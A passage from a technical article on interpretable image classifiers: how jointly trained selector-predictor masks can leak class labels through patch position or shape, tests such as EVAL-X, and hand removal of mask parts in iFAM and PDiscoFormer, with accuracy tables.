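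The guarantee also doesn't explain why the selector chose those patches. The selector receives the whole image, so it can recognise the class itself and encode it in the choice of patches. Suppose it keeps a few patches from the left half of every cat picture and a few from the right half of every dog picture. The predictor can then learn to answer "cat" whenever the patches are on the left, whatever they show. If the selector recognised the dog by the bench beside it, the bench has determined the answer even though the mask removes it. If a sofa replaced the bench, the selector may switch sides and change the prediction without violating the guarantee.

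Someone looking at one of these masks might see a patch of fur and find nothing wrong. They would notice the code only after comparing many masks from both classes.

### Selectors that reveal the label

Jethani and colleagues showed that the choice of pixels can itself encode the class in practice. They studied methods that train a selector and a predictor together and reward them for accurate predictions from few features. They proved that if the image fully determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the optimal solution selects at most one pixel per image. The predictor then identifies the class from that pixel's position.

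One such method, L2X, came close to this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from a single pixel. To find out how much information the selected pixels contained, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on images with a random half of the pixels hidden, so it could not learn the selector's code. Their method, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way, and BASE-X is a jointly trained version for comparison.

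| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

An accuracy of 11.4% is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. A predictor trained on random halves of images is almost never given a single pixel alone, which could account for some of the drop for very small selections. But no amount of training would let a predictor identify a digit from one pixel.

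The same problem appeared in medical images. On chest X-rays that were either normal or showed an enlarged heart, L2X reached 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% with EVAL-X, where guessing would give about 50%. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the jointly trained methods averaged between 2.29 and 3.57.

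Retraining a new predictor on the masked images would not reveal the problem, because it could learn the same code. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) gives a formal criterion. A selector leaks the label if knowing that it made a particular selection changes the probability of the label, even when the selected values are already known. In the cat and dog example, a patch of brown fur fits either animal, but knowing that this selector took it from the left reveals which animal it is.

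By this strict standard, even an accurate mask can leak information, because an object's outline is a clue to what it is. A hole shaped like a pair of sunglasses can still suggest sunglasses. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) tested this by removing the object from ImageNet pictures and asking a ResNet-50 to classify what remained. As a control, they cut each mask into four pieces and moved them to the opposite corners, which kept the hidden area the same size but destroyed the shape.

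Classes with distinctive outlines, such as sunglasses and obelisks, lost little accuracy when a grey or black mask covered the object precisely rather than in scattered pieces, which suggests that the network used the mask's outline to identify them. Colour may have helped too, since many sunglasses are black and many obelisks grey. Balasubramanian and Feizi reduced the effect by excluding the hidden area from computation in every layer of the network. Training on images with grey patches made the ResNet much more robust on average, but the network still used the mask's shape for some classes.

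A transformer trained on masked images can learn to infer the mask's outline from the positions of the remaining tokens, so deleting tokens does not guarantee that it ignores the mask's shape. On the bird photographs, some use of the outline may be harmless, since a bird's shape is a feature of the bird. It is more serious if the selector and predictor learn to use the mask as an arbitrary code, because the code can carry information from the background.

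### Do shaping losses prevent this?

Aniraj and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that iFAM's part-shaping losses limit it. This is plausible for crude codes, because the total variation loss discourages scattered patches and the equivariance loss would penalise a selector that always used the left side for cats. iFAM also doesn't penalise the number of selected patches, so it lacks the pressure towards tiny selections in Jethani and colleagues' proof.

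A code that moves with the object could still satisfy these losses. For example, the selector could include a little background around the head for one species and around the tail for another. At 518 by 518 pixels, the mask has 1,369 patches, which is more than enough to distinguish 200 species.

The available test of this reply is indirect. iFAM did worse on unusual backgrounds without these losses and with a single part, but accuracy does not measure leakage. Accuracy would also have fallen if the selector had chosen background patches without encoding anything, and it would have stayed high if the selector had recognised the bird correctly and encoded the species in its choice of patches. The version with a frozen transformer in stage 2 is somewhat reassuring, because that transformer could adapt much less to any code, yet accuracy fell by only a few points.

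A direct test would be to train a separate transformer on randomly masked images, as in EVAL-X, and then give it the patches that iFAM selects. If it were much less accurate than iFAM's stage 2, the masks would probably contain a code for the class. Another option is to train a classifier on the black-and-white masks alone and compare its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the true outlines. Nobody appears to have published either test for iFAM.

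*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) prevents simple codes in another way while still training both networks together. It replaces the hidden part of the input with values drawn at random from the data instead of zeros, so the predictor cannot easily tell what has been replaced. Its tests were mostly on tables of numbers, such as credit records. In a photograph, a patch from another picture rarely matches its neighbours, so a vision transformer could probably learn to recognise the replacements. Ideally the random values would fit the visible ones, but Ellinson and colleagues note that such values are hard to generate.

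### Removing a part by hand

A readable mask also lets a person correct the model without retraining it. Aniraj and colleagues took iFAM's eight-part MetaShift model and removed the part that covered indoor furnishings from the input to stage 2. Worst-group accuracy rose from 78.8% to 81.7%, which means the model classified seven or eight more of the 259 test dogs correctly. Removing any other part lowered worst-group accuracy or left it unchanged.

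They then removed individual patches that fitted their part poorly. For each part, they measured how far its patches in the training images lay from the part's prototype, and set a maximum distance that included 99% of them. At test time, any patch farther away than this counts as background. This is meant to catch unfamiliar objects that stage 1 has mistaken for part of the animal.

The table shows both steps for iFAM and for PDiscoFormer, which masks finished features. The SIIM-ACR figures are AUCs.

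| Model | MetaShift, average | MetaShift, worst group | SIIM-ACR, average | SIIM-ACR, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFAM | 84.5% | 78.8% | 92.1% | 65.9% |
| One part removed | 84.7% | 81.7% | 90.6% | 67.3% |
| Poorly fitting patches also removed | 84.8% | 83.0% | 91.1% | 69.0% |
| PDiscoFormer | 83.2% | 75.5% | 92.6% | 48.1% |
| One part removed | 85.2% | 76.8% | 92.6% | 48.1% |
| Poorly fitting patches also removed | 85.4% | 76.8% | 92.6% | 48.2% |

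The two steps helped PDiscoFormer's worst groups much less, and hardly at all on the X-rays. This is expected with late masking, which cannot remove information that has already spread to other parts.

On the X-rays, the removed part covered the centre of the chest, where drains often lie and a collapsed lung rarely appears. The two steps together raised the worst-group AUC by 3.1 points and lowered the average AUC by 1.0 point. Some loss is expected if the model had been using drains to classify the usual cases, but the removed part may also have contained real signs of disease.

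Removing poorly fitting patches also worked on its own for the 200 bird species on new backgrounds. With sixteen parts, the 99% threshold raised the masks' overlap with the true bird area from 70.2% to 73.1% and accuracy from 86.2% to 86.9%. A stricter 97% threshold gave slightly less overlap but higher accuracy, at 87.3%.

Knowing which part to remove is harder. Furniture is easy to recognise on a map of cats and dogs, but each part on the X-rays is an area of the torso, and choosing one takes medical knowledge. Aniraj and colleagues suggest automating the choice by removing each part in turn and checking every class's accuracy on validation images. However, if those images have the same backgrounds as the training set, removing the furniture could lower the accuracy on cats, and the procedure would keep the furniture part. Choosing fewer parts from the start was also more effective on MetaShift,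 where the four-part model reached 88.6% accuracy in the worst group without any intervention.
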